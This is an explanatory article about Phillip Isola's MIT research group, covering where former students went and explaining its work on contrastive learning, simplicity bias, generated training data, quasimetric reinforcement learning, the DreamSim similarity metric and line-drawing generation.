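# Phillip Isola's Research Group at MIT and the Influence of Its Students and Collaborators

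## The group, its members and where they went

Phillip Isola is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who leads a research group that studies how neural networks represent the world. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and image-recognition systems, learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers. The group's best-known idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed it in *Position* (2024), with Isola as the last of four authors.

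Several people who trained with Isola now work at large AI companies, and many researchers outside MIT work on convergence. The laboratory may not deserve credit for all of this. A former student can take a way of working into a new job, someone outside the group can learn a method from a published paper, and another team can reach the same result without having read the paper. The first step in telling these cases apart is to establish who belonged to the group and in what role.

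As an undergraduate at Yale, Isola studied computer science but did research with the psychologist Brian Scholl. After a year at a small video game company, he began a PhD in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. His thesis was about perceptual grouping, or how people and machines organise the parts of an image into objects. He then worked as a postdoc with Alexei Efros at the University of California, Berkeley, on programs that turn one kind of image into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. MIT offered him a faculty post, which he delayed by a year to work at OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, a profile that his department, MIT EECS, published in November 2025, describes him as a newly tenured associate professor.

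In that profile Isola credits his PhD adviser, the vision scientist Ted Adelson, with a focus on fundamental principles rather than benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems. Isola runs his own group in the same spirit, though he admits that looking for unexpected results makes it hard to keep the team working together and funded. Whether other people found the group's ideas worth reusing is therefore a better guide to its influence than its place on any leaderboard.

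### What the group studies

On the group's page, as of April 2026, Isola writes that the goal is to understand the fundamental principles of intelligence, and "human-like" intelligence in particular. He uses the term for intelligence that runs on neural networks, adapts to many kinds of task and emerges as an embodied agent interacts with a rich environment, whether or not the system copies people.

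Isola lists two current questions. The first is how far models that learn from different data develop similar representations, and what different kinds of intelligence have in common. The 2024 hypothesis addresses this question, as does newer work on unpaired data, such as a set of images and a set of texts that nobody has matched to one another. In its 2025 paper on the subject, the group uses unpaired data to improve a model that handles only one of the two types.

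The other question is how intelligence can arise "from scratch", without imitating the cultural products of another intelligence. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it inherits a great deal from human culture. The group has looked for other starting points: training data generated by simple computer programs, a simulated world in which many agents compete (Neural MMO), and an automated search for artificial life, meaning simulations with lifelike behaviour. The search for artificial life uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks trained on human-made data, so it still draws on human culture even if the simulations themselves contain none.

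Isola says he also wants to understand intelligence so that people can prevent its harms and enjoy its benefits. The six projects he lists under the two questions are basic science rather than safety techniques. They are meant to serve this aim indirectly, because people who know how these systems work should be better able to bring them safely into society.

### Representations, encoders and modalities

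The first of those questions depends on what a representation is. Suppose a network turns the word "cat" into the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.2), "dog" into (0.8, 0.3) and "invoice" into (0.1, 0.9). Each pair is the network's representation of that word and gives the coordinates of a point on a graph. The points for "cat" and "dog" are about 0.14 apart, while "invoice" is about 1.06 from "cat" and 0.92 from "dog". Training can pull the points for "cat" and "dog" together just because the two words turn up in similar sentences, without anyone telling the network that both are animals.

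An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into such a list of numbers. Real encoders produce lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to draw, but distance works the same way.

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or sound. A second encoder might take photographs instead of words, turning a picture of a cat into (−3, 6), a picture of a dog into (−3, 5) and a picture of an invoice into (4, −2). These numbers are very different from the first set, and the distances are on another scale: 1 between cat and dog, about 10.6 between cat and invoice, and about 9.9 between dog and invoice. But the arrangement is the same in both networks, with the dog as the cat's nearest neighbour and the invoice far from both but a little closer to the dog.

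Researchers who compare networks look for this kind of agreement, called representational similarity. It is the degree to which two networks agree on which inputs are alike, even if their numbers differ. Three inputs are weak evidence of it because they form only three pairs, so two unrelated networks would pick the same closest pair by chance one time in three. Serious comparisons use far more inputs.

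Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) introduces the same idea with a human example. A person who has read a story about dogs may remember the story when they see a dog in a park, because their concept of a dog is not tied to either words or pictures. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network trained only on text and one trained only on images develop anything comparable.

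### Members and their later careers

In April 2026 the group had ten PhD students, one postdoctoral researcher and two undergraduates. The members who contributed most to its influence held different positions, and some are still there.

| Person | Role with Isola | Latest known post | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonglong Tian | PhD graduate | Tencent, head of multimodal models for the Hunyuan team (reported) | September 2026 |
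| Minyoung Huh | PhD graduate | OpenAI, member of technical staff (announced) | September 2025 |
| Tongzhou Wang | PhD graduate | OpenAI | undated |
| Lucy Chai | PhD graduate | Google, research scientist (directory listing) | May 2026 |
| Yen-Chen Lin | PhD graduate | NVIDIA, research scientist | December 2025 |
| Stephanie Fu | Undergraduate researcher, then master's student | PhD student at Berkeley | June 2026 |
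| Shobhita Sundaram | PhD student | PhD student at MIT | April 2026 |
| Caroline Chan | PhD student | PhD student at MIT | August 2026 |

Tian has changed jobs the most. According to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencents LLM team*, Tian took a PhD under Isola, worked on visual perception models at Google Research and then Google DeepMind until May 2024, and joined OpenAI that October. The Chinese internet company Tencent confirmed Tian's move there in July 2026. According to 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a Tencent representative said that Tian would take part in research on vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together.

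The more senior title came two months later, according to press reports. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that Tian now heads multimodal models for Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models, and answers directly to Shunyu Yao, who runs the company's foundation-model work. Learning representations across modalities was already a speciality of Tian's during the doctorate, so this job continues doctoral work more visibly than any other former member's. The reports do not describe the methods Tian uses at Tencent.

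Huh, the first author of the 2024 hypothesis paper, worked at MIT with both Isola and the roboticist Pulkit Agrawal. In September 2025, Huh's homepage still said that Huh would be joining OpenAI as a member of technical staff, a title that doesn't specify the work. The newest papers on the homepage are from 2024, so Huh may well have moved earlier than the table's 2025 date. Wang, a co-author of the hypothesis paper, also went to OpenAI. Tian spent time there too, so three of the group's PhD graduates have had a connection with OpenAI, where Isola worked before starting the group.

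Fewer sources cover Lucy Chai. In a 2022 fellowship profile on Facebook's research site, Chai named Isola as PhD adviser and image synthesis, the generation of pictures by computer, as the field. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Chai's 2023 MIT thesis on that subject. The only source for Chai's current job is The Org, a third-party directory that lists Google as the employer. Nothing contradicts that listing, but it is weaker evidence than a statement from Chai or Google.

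Fu did undergraduate research at MIT under three advisers, including Isola, then took a master's degree with Isola and left for a PhD at Berkeley with Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher. Fu's stated interests there are human visual intelligence and using knowledge of it to build better representations, which is close to the subject of the papers Fu wrote with Isola.

Sundaram and Chan have not left the group. Sundaram was a fourth-year PhD student in February 2026, had interned at Meta, Google DeepMind and Apple, and was still listed as a group member in April. Chan, who is also supervised by the computer graphics researcher Frédo Durand, was still a PhD student in August 2026. Neither has taken a permanent job elsewhere yet, so any influence their work has had so far has come through papers and collaborations.

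Lin, another former PhD student, worked with Isola and the roboticist Alberto Rodriguez on methods that help robots handle objects and work out their position from images. Lin is now a research scientist at the chip company NVIDIA and lists generative AI, rather than robotics, as their main interest.

Brian Cheung, a collaborator, shares first authorship of the hypothesis paper but does not appear on the group's list of members, so crediting the hypothesis to "Isola's students" would leave Cheung out. Cheung has continued to work with the group, publishing *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* in 2025 with Isola and Sophie Wang, an undergraduate in the group (not the Tongzhou Wang of the 2024 paper).

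The line between members and collaborators isn't fixed either. A paper that Tian co-wrote with Sundaram and Isola appeared in 2025, after Tian had worked at Google and joined OpenAI. Chai and Fu co-wrote a 2024 paper about human judgements of visual similarity with Sundaram, Isola and Darrell, Fu's adviser at Berkeley. Former members carried ideas away from MIT, and some kept developing them with the people who had stayed, which makes it hard to separate the group's own work from its influence on others.

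Credit for the students' training is just as hard to assign. Huh, Chan and Lin each had a second supervisor at MIT. Before Isola supervised them, Huh and Chan had also worked as undergraduates at Berkeley with Efros, who was Isola's postdoctoral mentor. They could have picked up an interest in learning from images without human labels from either Efros or Isola. Some of the group's apparent influence may therefore come from a longer-lived circle of vision researchers at Berkeley and MIT.

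Isola's teaching reaches many more people than his group does. The deep learning course that he and other MIT faculty started grew from 30 students in its first year to more than 700 in autumn 2025, and he and his co-authors have put their computer vision textbook online for free. Nobody has traced where the course's students went afterwards.

### Isola on AI agents

In *Q&A* (2026), an MIT News interview from 30 June, Isola discussed AI agents, which he defines as AI that takes actions in the world, such as moving a robot arm or booking a flight. He explained that most companies that sell agents start from one of the same few language models and add tools and a memory. The main obstacle is a shortage of training data. Few records show exactly where to move the mouse or what to do when a booking fails, so an agent often has to learn by trial and error.

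He thought that coding agents had been the most successful because an agent can try a solution, check whether the answer is right and try again until it finds a good strategy. His chief worry was that people may not put enough effort into verifying the results because it is so easy to hand the work over, and he said that this was already leading to bugs and leaks of private data. An automatic check can confirm that a program gives the right output but miss that it exposes someone's data if nobody thought to test for that, so even agents trained this way need a person to check their work.

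Isola pointed out that even a very competent agent can go wrong if a person's instructions are too vague, and that people are more likely to give such instructions when they think less about the consequences. He also raised the concern that people who rely on agents for homework, code and mathematics may lose those skills before the technology is ready to take over fully.

He doubted that complete automation was appropriate for medicine, security and high-level business policy, because the technology might not be ready and people might not be comfortable with it even if it were. He contrasted agents with analytical systems that predict the possible outcomes of a decision and leave the choice to a person. He gave these expert judgements in an interview, without measurements to support them. They agree with his comments to MIT EECS the previous autumn that AI able to learn and apply knowledge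 as well as people can was not far off, and that he expected humans to keep "a lot of agency and control" alongside it.

In the interview, Isola asked whether the next agents will need new kinds of network that learn from video, physical forces and radar, or whether a language model that is good enough at code could work out the physical world with only a camera and a keyboard. He left the question undecided. The group's research is relevant to it, although Isola did not draw that connection. If models of text and models of images do come to represent things alike, the second route looks more promising, because a language model would already have part of what it needs.

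## Contrastive learning and simple representations: Tian, Wang and Huh

During their doctorates, Yonglong Tian, Tongzhou Wang and Minyoung Huh each studied why training leads an encoder to one representation rather than another. Tian and Wang worked on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place related inputs close together and unrelated inputs far apart. Huh studied how a network's depth biases it toward simple representations.

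### Picking the true partner

Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019) conjectured in *Contrastive Multiview Coding* that the useful information about a scene, which a representation should keep, is whatever several views of it share. A "view" is any partial record of the scene, such as its brightness, its colours or the distance to each surface. For example, people can see, hear and feel a dog, so its presence is shared across views, whereas the position of a camera makes no difference to how the dog sounds.

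Their main experiment splits each photograph into a brightness picture and a colour picture, and separate encoders turn the two pictures into vectors. Training adjusts both encoders so that a brightness picture scores higher with its own colour picture than with many colour pictures from other photographs. Nobody has to label the photographs, because the correct match is already known.

The score for a pair is

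h(v₁, v₂) = exp(z₁·z₂ / τ)

Here v₁ is the brightness picture, v₂ is a colour picture, and z₁ and z₂ are their representations, scaled to length 1. The inner product z₁·z₂ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how much small differences change the score.

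The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −E[ log( h(v₁, v₂⁺) / Σⱼ h(v₁, v₂ʲ) ) ]

Here v₂⁺ is the true partner, and the sum runs over all k + 1 candidates v₂ʲ, the true partner and k decoys. E is the average over random draws of pictures and decoys, and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction is the probability the system assigns to the right answer, so the loss falls toward zero as that probability approaches 1. Tian and colleagues also run the test in the other direction, from colour to brightness, and add the two losses.

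Suppose the inner product is 0.8 for the true partner and 0.1 for each of two decoys. At a temperature of 0.5, the true partner gets a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.40. At 0.07, the temperature in the paper's main experiment, the probability exceeds 0.9999 and the loss is close to zero. At a low temperature, only decoys that score nearly as well as the true partner have much effect on training.

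That experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, with 16,384 decoys for each picture. Encoding that many decoys at every step would have been too slow, so Tian and colleagues reused stored representations from earlier steps, even though some were slightly out of date. To test the encoders, they froze them and trained a simple linear classifier on their output. The best version chose the right category out of 1,000 for 70.6% of images, which was competitive with other label-free methods of the time.

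On a set of 1,449 indoor scenes, the team started with brightness and added three more views: colour, depth and surface orientation. The encoder got better at labelling the parts of a scene with each addition. With all four views it labelled 57.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 57.8% for a network trained directly on the labels and 45.5% for a frozen random encoder.

However, sharing more information between the two views helped only up to a point. When the views were patches of one image, patches a moderate distance apart worked best. The encoder has nothing to learn from views that share no information, and it has no noise to discard when they share everything.

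The team wrote that its core ideas had been in the literature for decades, and it adapted its loss from Contrastive Predictive Coding, a 2018 method by Aaron van den Oord and colleagues. Later use of contrastive learning is therefore not, by itself, a sign of the group's influence. The team's own contribution was to extend the method to any number of views and find out which choices mattered. In one controlled comparison, contrastive training beat training an encoder to predict one view from another by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

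### What the ideal encoder computes

The ideal solution to the loss can be worked out without training. Let p(v₂) be how often a colour picture appears overall, and p(v₂ | v₁) how often it appears with the brightness picture v₁. Suppose an observer knows these frequencies and has to guess which of the k + 1 candidates is the true partner of v₁.

If candidate j is the partner, it came from p(v₂ | v₁) and every other candidate came from p(v₂). The probability of drawing the whole set is then p(v₂ʲ | v₁) multiplied by p(v₂ⁱ) for each other candidate i. Dividing by the product of p(v₂ⁱ) over all candidates, which is the same whichever one is the partner, leaves the ratio

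r(v₁, v₂ʲ) = p(v₂ʲ | v₁) / p(v₂ʲ) = p(v₁, v₂ʲ) / (p(v₁) p(v₂ʲ))

The observer's best probability for candidate j is its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. The system's own probability has the same form, with h in place of r, and the loss is smallest when the two probabilities agree. They agree when h equals r times some factor c that is the same for every candidate. Taking logarithms gives

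z₁·z₂ / τ = log r(v₁, v₂) + log c

The term log r is the pointwise mutual information of the two pictures, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. It is 0 for pictures that occur together as often as expected by chance and about 1.39 for pictures that occur together four times as often. At a temperature of 1, the inner product of two representations equals the pictures' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. At any other temperature τ, it equals τ times that sum.

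So far, c could differ from one brightness picture to the next. The loss in the other direction rules this out because it requires a factor that does not depend on the brightness picture. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), the paper behind the group's best-known idea, reaches the same conclusion for a single encoder by symmetry, since swapping the two inputs changes neither the inner product nor the pointwise mutual information.

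The derivation follows van den Oord's, but Isola was interested in the quantity before then. Between 2014 and 2016, before he had a group, he used pointwise mutual information to measure similarity when grouping visual material.

A real encoder may be unable to reach this ideal. Vectors of length 1 have inner products between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 0.07 the left-hand side ranges only from about −14 to 14, but the pointwise mutual information of a pair that never occurs together is minus infinity. Even if the vectors can have any length, some tables of numbers can't be produced as inner products. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that an exact solution exists if the world is "smooth enough". The proof assumes that different events occur together at similar rates and no more often than chance, and that each event recurs close to itself often enough.

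The paper calls such conditions mild, but this one seems stricter than that. With N kinds of event, the required rate of recurrence grows in proportion to e^(Nδ), where δ is the width of the range that contains the logarithms of the other rates. In a world with a million kinds of event, δ would have to be tiny. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an exact solution may exist in worlds that don't meet it.

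### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020) described the same loss geometrically in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Representations of length 1 lie on a sphere, usually in many dimensions. The logarithm of the fraction in the loss splits into two terms. The first contains only the inner product of the true partners and is best when they coincide. The second adds up the scores of all the candidates and, with very many decoys, is best when points spread evenly over the sphere.

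Wang and Isola named these properties alignment and uniformity. Alignment here is purely geometric and has nothing to do with making AI safe. With f(x) for the representation of an input x, and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, their measures are

L_align = E‖f(x) − f(y)‖², averaged over pairs of true partners x and y

L_uniform = log E[ exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) ], averaged over inputs x and y drawn independently

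Lower is better for both. The square in the alignment formula and the factor of 2 in the uniformity formula are Wang and Isola's defaults, and other values are possible.

Two points are enough to show how uniformity works. If they coincide, the distance is 0, the exponential is 1, and its logarithm is 0. If they lie at opposite ends of the sphere, the distance is 2 and its square is 4, so the exponential is e⁻⁸ and the logarithm is −8. This calculation compares each point only with the other one, as Wang and Isola's published code does. If the points were drawn independently, as in the formula, half the pairs would match a point with itself on average, and the value would be log((1 + e⁻⁸)/2), or about −0.69, for opposite points and still 0 for coinciding points.

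An encoder needs both alignment and uniformity. It could align inputs perfectly by sending them all to one point, which would make the representation useless, or achieve good uniformity while placing paired inputs as far apart as unrelated ones. In experiments on images and text, Wang and Isola found that the two measures together agreed well with how useful a representation was for later tasks. Training directly on these measures worked about as well as training with the contrastive loss, or better.

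Yet an encoder could score perfectly on both and still place a cat beside an invoice, as long as each picture's two views coincided and the pictures together covered the sphere evenly. In a finite set of photographs, each brightness picture has just one colour partner, so the frequencies give no reason to put the cat nearer to a dog either. Something else must help explain why trained encoders group similar things together, and one candidate is the network's bias toward some of the many solutions that fit its training data.

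### The low-rank simplicity bias

In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (2021), Huh, Mobahi and four colleagues, including Isola and Brian Cheung, looked for such a preference. They asked why networks with far more adjustable parameters than training examples often do well on new examples, when the networks could just memorise the old ones.

Their measure of simplicity was effective rank. The ordinary rank of a matrix, or table of numbers, counts the independent directions in which it varies, however slight the variation. Effective rank also takes account of how evenly the variation is shared out. The calculation starts from the matrix's singular values, which give its strength in each direction, and divides each by their total to get shares σ̄ᵢ that add up to 1. The effective rank is then

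ρ = −Σᵢ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ

Four equal shares give log 4, or about 1.39. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the result is about 0.17, although the ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. Huh and colleagues applied the measure to a table of similarities between a network's representations of different inputs. A low value means the representations vary mainly along a few directions.

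They began with untrained networks of several depths, from 1 to 16 layers. For each depth, they drew 4,096 random settings of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and found that deeper networks tended to have lower effective rank. The reason is easiest to see in a linear network, where each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. A product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors, so each added layer can remove directions but can't restore them. For infinitely wide linear networks with random weights, they proved that effective rank never rises as layers are added.

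The pattern persisted after training, including in non-linear networks with a range of activation functions, the simple operations between layers that let a network compute more than a single matrix could. The team also trained linear networks of different depths with five standard optimisers, which adjust the weights, and with random search, which picks the best of 100,000 random networks. Deeper networks ended with lower effective rank under all six methods, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't be the only cause.

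The starting point didn't fully explain the difference either, because shallow networks initialized from the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network still tended to end up with higher rank than deep ones. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger proportion of a deep network's possible weight settings give low-rank representations, so almost any search is likely to find one.

To test whether the bias is useful, they replaced single layers with several linear layers in a row. These can be multiplied into one matrix, so the network gets deeper without being able to compute anything new. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories of small images, making a small network's layers four times as deep raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5%. On ImageNet, the gain was 1.8 points for an 8-layer network and 0.4 for an 18-layer one, and there was no gain for a 34-layer one. Very deep networks also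 struggled to fit linear functions of high rank. The bias helps when the pattern in the data is simple, but too much of it does harm.

Galanti, Siegel and colleagues later showed, in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, that training itself can push a network's weight matrices towards low rank. This happens when training combines small random batches with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Smaller batches and higher learning rates strengthen the effect. Huh's result concerns representations rather than weights, so both causes could operate in the same network.

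### Tian: from learning on images to generating them

By 2023, text-to-image generators were good enough to supply training data. In *StableRep*, a collaboration between Google Research and MIT, Tian, Fan and colleagues including Isola (2023) replaced photographs with images from Stable Diffusion, an open-source generator. They generated ten images for each caption and treated any two of them as a matching pair. Because each image has several correct matches, the loss compares the system's probabilities with a target that divides the probability equally among those matches.

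Using captions from one large dataset, an encoder trained this way reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier. CLIP, a widely used method that matches pictures to their captions, reached 70.3% with the same captions and the original photographs, but fell to 67.8% when Tian and colleagues trained it on generated images. StableRep's advantage came at least partly from having several pictures per caption, which are hard to collect at scale from real photographs. StableRep also relied indirectly on real photographs, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge number of them.

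A follow-up, *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023), expanded the training set to 600 million generated images. After further training on ImageNet, the larger of its two main models reached 87.9% accuracy there. On other classification datasets, the method performed about as well as DINO v2, a strong model trained on real images. Both teams had chosen training data to cover those datasets, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks the data wasn't chosen to cover.

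Some of Tian's more recent papers are about image generation itself. *Fluid* (2024) builds pictures from text piece by piece, with each piece depending on those already made. The pieces, or tokens, are continuous, so they can take any numerical value rather than coming from a fixed list. *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers* (2025) is about training the network that compresses images into tokens. The network learns to recover an image after noise has corrupted its tokens. The two papers appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025 and 2026 respectively, according to ML Anthology's publication list for Tianhong Li, one of Tian's co-authors. Tian wrote both with Lijie Fan, the joint first author of StableRep, but without Isola. The 2025 paper that Tian wrote with Isola and Sundaram is about personalised representations.

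### Wang: distances that depend on direction

On Wang and Isola's sphere, the distance from one point to another is the same in both directions. That is a poor model of the cost of getting somewhere. Stepping off a ledge might take one second and climbing back up thirty. The triangle inequality still holds, because the cheapest way from a state s to a goal g can't cost more than going through some third state w:

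d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

A quasimetric is a distance that obeys this rule but need not be symmetric. Wang, Antonio Torralba, Isola and Amy Zhang used quasimetrics in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023). Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding or penalising the results of its actions. In their method, the agent learns the distance from any state to any goal, and can then choose actions that shorten it.

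The method requires the learned distance for each recorded step to be no greater than the step's cost, and makes the distances between other states and goals as large as it can. The triangle inequality limits these distances. If one recorded route to a goal takes two steps that cost 1 each and another takes a single step that costs 5, the distance can't exceed 2. If enough steps are recorded and actions have predictable results, the largest permitted distance is the cost of the lowest-cost route, even if nobody recorded that route from start to finish.

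Vivek Myers and colleagues, working outside Isola's group and with no former member among them, took up the approach from a published paper. They extended it in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, by combining quasimetric distances with contrastive learning, where a state's true partner is one that the agent reaches later. Contrastive methods were weak at joining pieces of different recorded routes, and earlier quasimetric methods were weak when the same action could have different results. The combined method improved on both weaknesses in standard tests.

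### Huh: training with low-rank parts

Huh returned to low rank in *Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters* (2024), with Cheung, Jeremy Bernstein, Isola and Pulkit Agrawal. A low-rank adapter adjusts a trained network by learning relatively few new numbers. It keeps a large weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

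A single adapter of this kind is too limited to train a network from scratch, because its correction can change the matrix in at most eight independent directions. Huh and colleagues therefore trained several adapters in parallel on different computers and periodically merged them into the main weights. Corrections that point in different directions add up to one of higher rank, and the computers need to exchange information less often than in ordinary parallel training. In tests on image-recognition networks, the method was competitive with standard training. The low-rank bias of 2021 concerned a network's final representations, which can be simple even if the weight changes that produced them are not.

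## Visual similarity and image translation: Fu, Sundaram, Chai and Chan

Contrastive learning uses information about which inputs belong together, but not about how similar two unrelated photographs look to a person. Stephanie Fu, Shobhita Sundaram and Lucy Chai helped collect such judgments from people. Caroline Chan worked on turning one kind of image into another, such as a photograph into a line drawing, while keeping what matters to a viewer.

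### DreamSim

A perceptual similarity metric scores how alike two images look and is fitted to human judgements. The most widely used one in 2023 was LPIPS, which Isola had published in 2018 with Richard Zhang, Alexei Efros and others. It compares small patches, so it can miss that a dog has turned its head or that a second dog has appeared. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted a metric that also accounted for pose, layout, viewpoint and the number of objects.

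They first used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets of images, each with a reference and two candidates. All three images in a triplet came from the same prompt, "An image of a" followed by the name of one of many categories, so the category alone doesn't determine which candidate is closer to the reference.

Online workers then chose the candidate that looked more like the reference. Some questions were traps in which one candidate was the reference itself. About a fifth of the workers failed at least one trap, and the team discarded all their answers. Over ten rounds of voting, the team dropped any triplet on which valid votes disagreed. Workers saw triplets 477,964 times in all and were paid a total of $4,779.64. The final set had 20,019 triplets with about seven unanimous votes each, or roughly 142,000 votes.

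The team required unanimity because it wanted quick judgements that all observers share, rather than reasoned choices that depend on what each person notices. This also makes the dataset easier than everyday comparisons. Because the team removed nearly 80,000 triplets on which people disagreed, a metric's score on the dataset is weak evidence of how it handles such images.

The last step was to fine-tune existing encoders on the votes. Fu and colleagues joined the outputs of three: CLIP, its open-source version OpenCLIP, and DINO, which learned from images without captions. The distance between two images is 1 minus the inner product of their representations, scaled to length 1. The loss for a triplet is

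L = max(0, 0.05 − y(d₀ − d₁))

Here d₀ and d₁ are the distances from the reference to the two candidates, and y is 1 if people chose candidate 1 and −1 if they chose candidate 0. Suppose people chose candidate 1, and d₀ is 0.30 and d₁ is 0.28. Candidate 1 is correctly closer to the reference, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03 and training widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero. The encoders were tuned with low-rank adapters, the small corrections that Huh later used to train whole networks. This meant adjusting only about 0.67% as many numbers as the encoders contain, and it worked better than retraining everything.

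The team tested the metrics on about 2,100 triplets that it had kept out of training. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Metric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| PSNR, which compares single pixels | 57.1% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP, best version | 83.1% |
| DISTS, which compares structure and texture | 86.0% |
| DINO, best version | 90.1% |
| Three encoders joined, before tuning | 90.8% |
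| DreamSim | 96.2% |

Most of the improvement over LPIPS came from the newer encoders, which reached 90.8% agreement before any training on the votes. Training on the votes added 5.4 points, removing more than half of the remaining disagreements. Five training runs averaged 95.9%, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

DreamSim also worked on images that were not AI-generated. In a test of image search, workers picked the most similar of five results, each found with a different metric. For a collection that includes sketches and cartoons, they chose DreamSim's result 36.8% of the time and OpenCLIP's 28.7%. For everyday photographs, they chose DreamSim's result 33.6% of the time and DINO's 28.1%.

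However, the tuning made the encoders match human judgments less closely on THINGS, a dataset about which concepts are alike rather than which pictures look alike. DreamSim therefore measures appearance more than meaning. Several of the same researchers later applied the approach to virtual reality, collecting people's preferences between stereoscopic images on a headset and training a model to predict them.

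### Which tasks benefit from human judgements

A metric that agrees with people is useful for comparing pictures, but tuning an encoder to agree with them might make it better or worse at other tasks. Sundaram, Fu and six colleagues tested this in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (2024). They tuned five encoders, and a combination of three, on the DreamSim triplets and compared each with its original version. One of the five, from Tian and colleagues, had already learned from generated images, so any change in it more likely came from the human votes than from seeing generated images.

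| Task | Comparisons in which tuning helped | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 | CLIP's average error on simple rendered scenes fell from 1.09 to 0.81 objects |
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | 18 of 18 | The joined encoders' first result was right 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5% |
| Labelling the parts of a scene | 16 of 20 | DINO labelled 60.2% of pixels correctly on one dataset, up from 54.8% |
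| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 | DINO's error on one set of indoor scenes fell from 4.90 to 4.79 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 | DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds fell from 95.9% to 89.7% |

The benefit also depended on the encoder. Across the depth and scene-labelling tests, DINO improved in 27 of 28 comparisons, but its successor DINOv2 improved in only 16. DINOv2's original training had drawn on several of the test datasets, so tuning it on different pictures may have made it less suited to them.

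Tuned encoders were also better at finding useful examples for another model. The team gave OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model, the three labelled images nearest to each new image. The model classified the new images more accurately when a tuned encoder had selected the examples, even for medical pictures.

Sundaram and Fu's team suggested that classification got worse because training that pulls similar-looking images together may obscure the differences a classifier needs, such as those between two similar dog breeds. The gains in counting were more surprising, because nobody had asked the workers to count. Many triplets happened to contain different numbers of objects, and people seem to consider number when they judge similarity.

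More training data alone can't explain the gains. When the team tuned encoders on equally large sets of other triplets, distorted image patches and ImageNet categories had little effect on counting and garment search, and concept judgements from THINGS made the encoders worse. Even with the DreamSim triplets, performance on garment search started to decline after about 1,000 training steps.

Other researchers were also using human judgements to adjust encoders. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), which uses brain recordings to work out what a person is looking at, describes DreamSim alongside two such methods. One of them is gLocal, by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, from the same year as DreamSim. Muttenthaler later co-wrote the 2024 follow-up. The group's own contribution was a large set of judgements about pose, layout and number, and evidence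 about when such judgements help.

After studying what people in general see, Sundaram worked on adapting vision models to one person's needs. *Personalized Representation from Personalized Generation* (2025), with Julia Chae, Tian, Sara Beery and Isola, is about recognising a particular object, such as someone's own mug, from a few photographs. An image generator produces more pictures of the object, and contrastive learning tunes an encoder on them. The tuned encoder did better than the general-purpose one at tasks ranging from recognising the object to marking its outline.

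### Line drawings without paired examples

A photograph and a line drawing of the same scene differ at nearly every pixel, so comparing them pixel by pixel is of little use. Researchers can train a model to translate between them using photographs that artists have traced, but such collections are small and often cover only one kind of subject. In *Learning To Generate Line Drawings That Convey Geometry and Semantics*, Chan, Durand and Isola (2022) needed only a set of photographs and an unmatched set of drawings.

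In unpaired training, a second network learns to tell the translator's drawings from real ones, and the translator learns to make drawings that this network classifies as real. This teaches the translator style, but the second network could still accept a convincing drawing of the wrong scene. Chan and her co-authors therefore treated a drawing as an encoding of the scene and added losses that measure how much of the scene a network can recover from it.

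For the geometry loss, one network predicts depth from the drawing alone and another estimates it from the photograph. The loss grows with the difference between the two. If the translator leaves out the edge between a table and the wall behind it, the depth becomes harder to recover and the loss rises. The semantic loss passes the photograph and the drawing through CLIP and penalises the distance between the two representations. This should keep a drawing of a cat recognisable as a cat, even if its lines also fit another animal. A third loss measures how well a network can rebuild the photograph's appearance from the drawing.

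The *informative drawings* project page reports better results than earlier unpaired methods on portraits and arbitrary photographs. However, the losses depend on what networks can extract from a drawing, which may differ from what a person sees in it.

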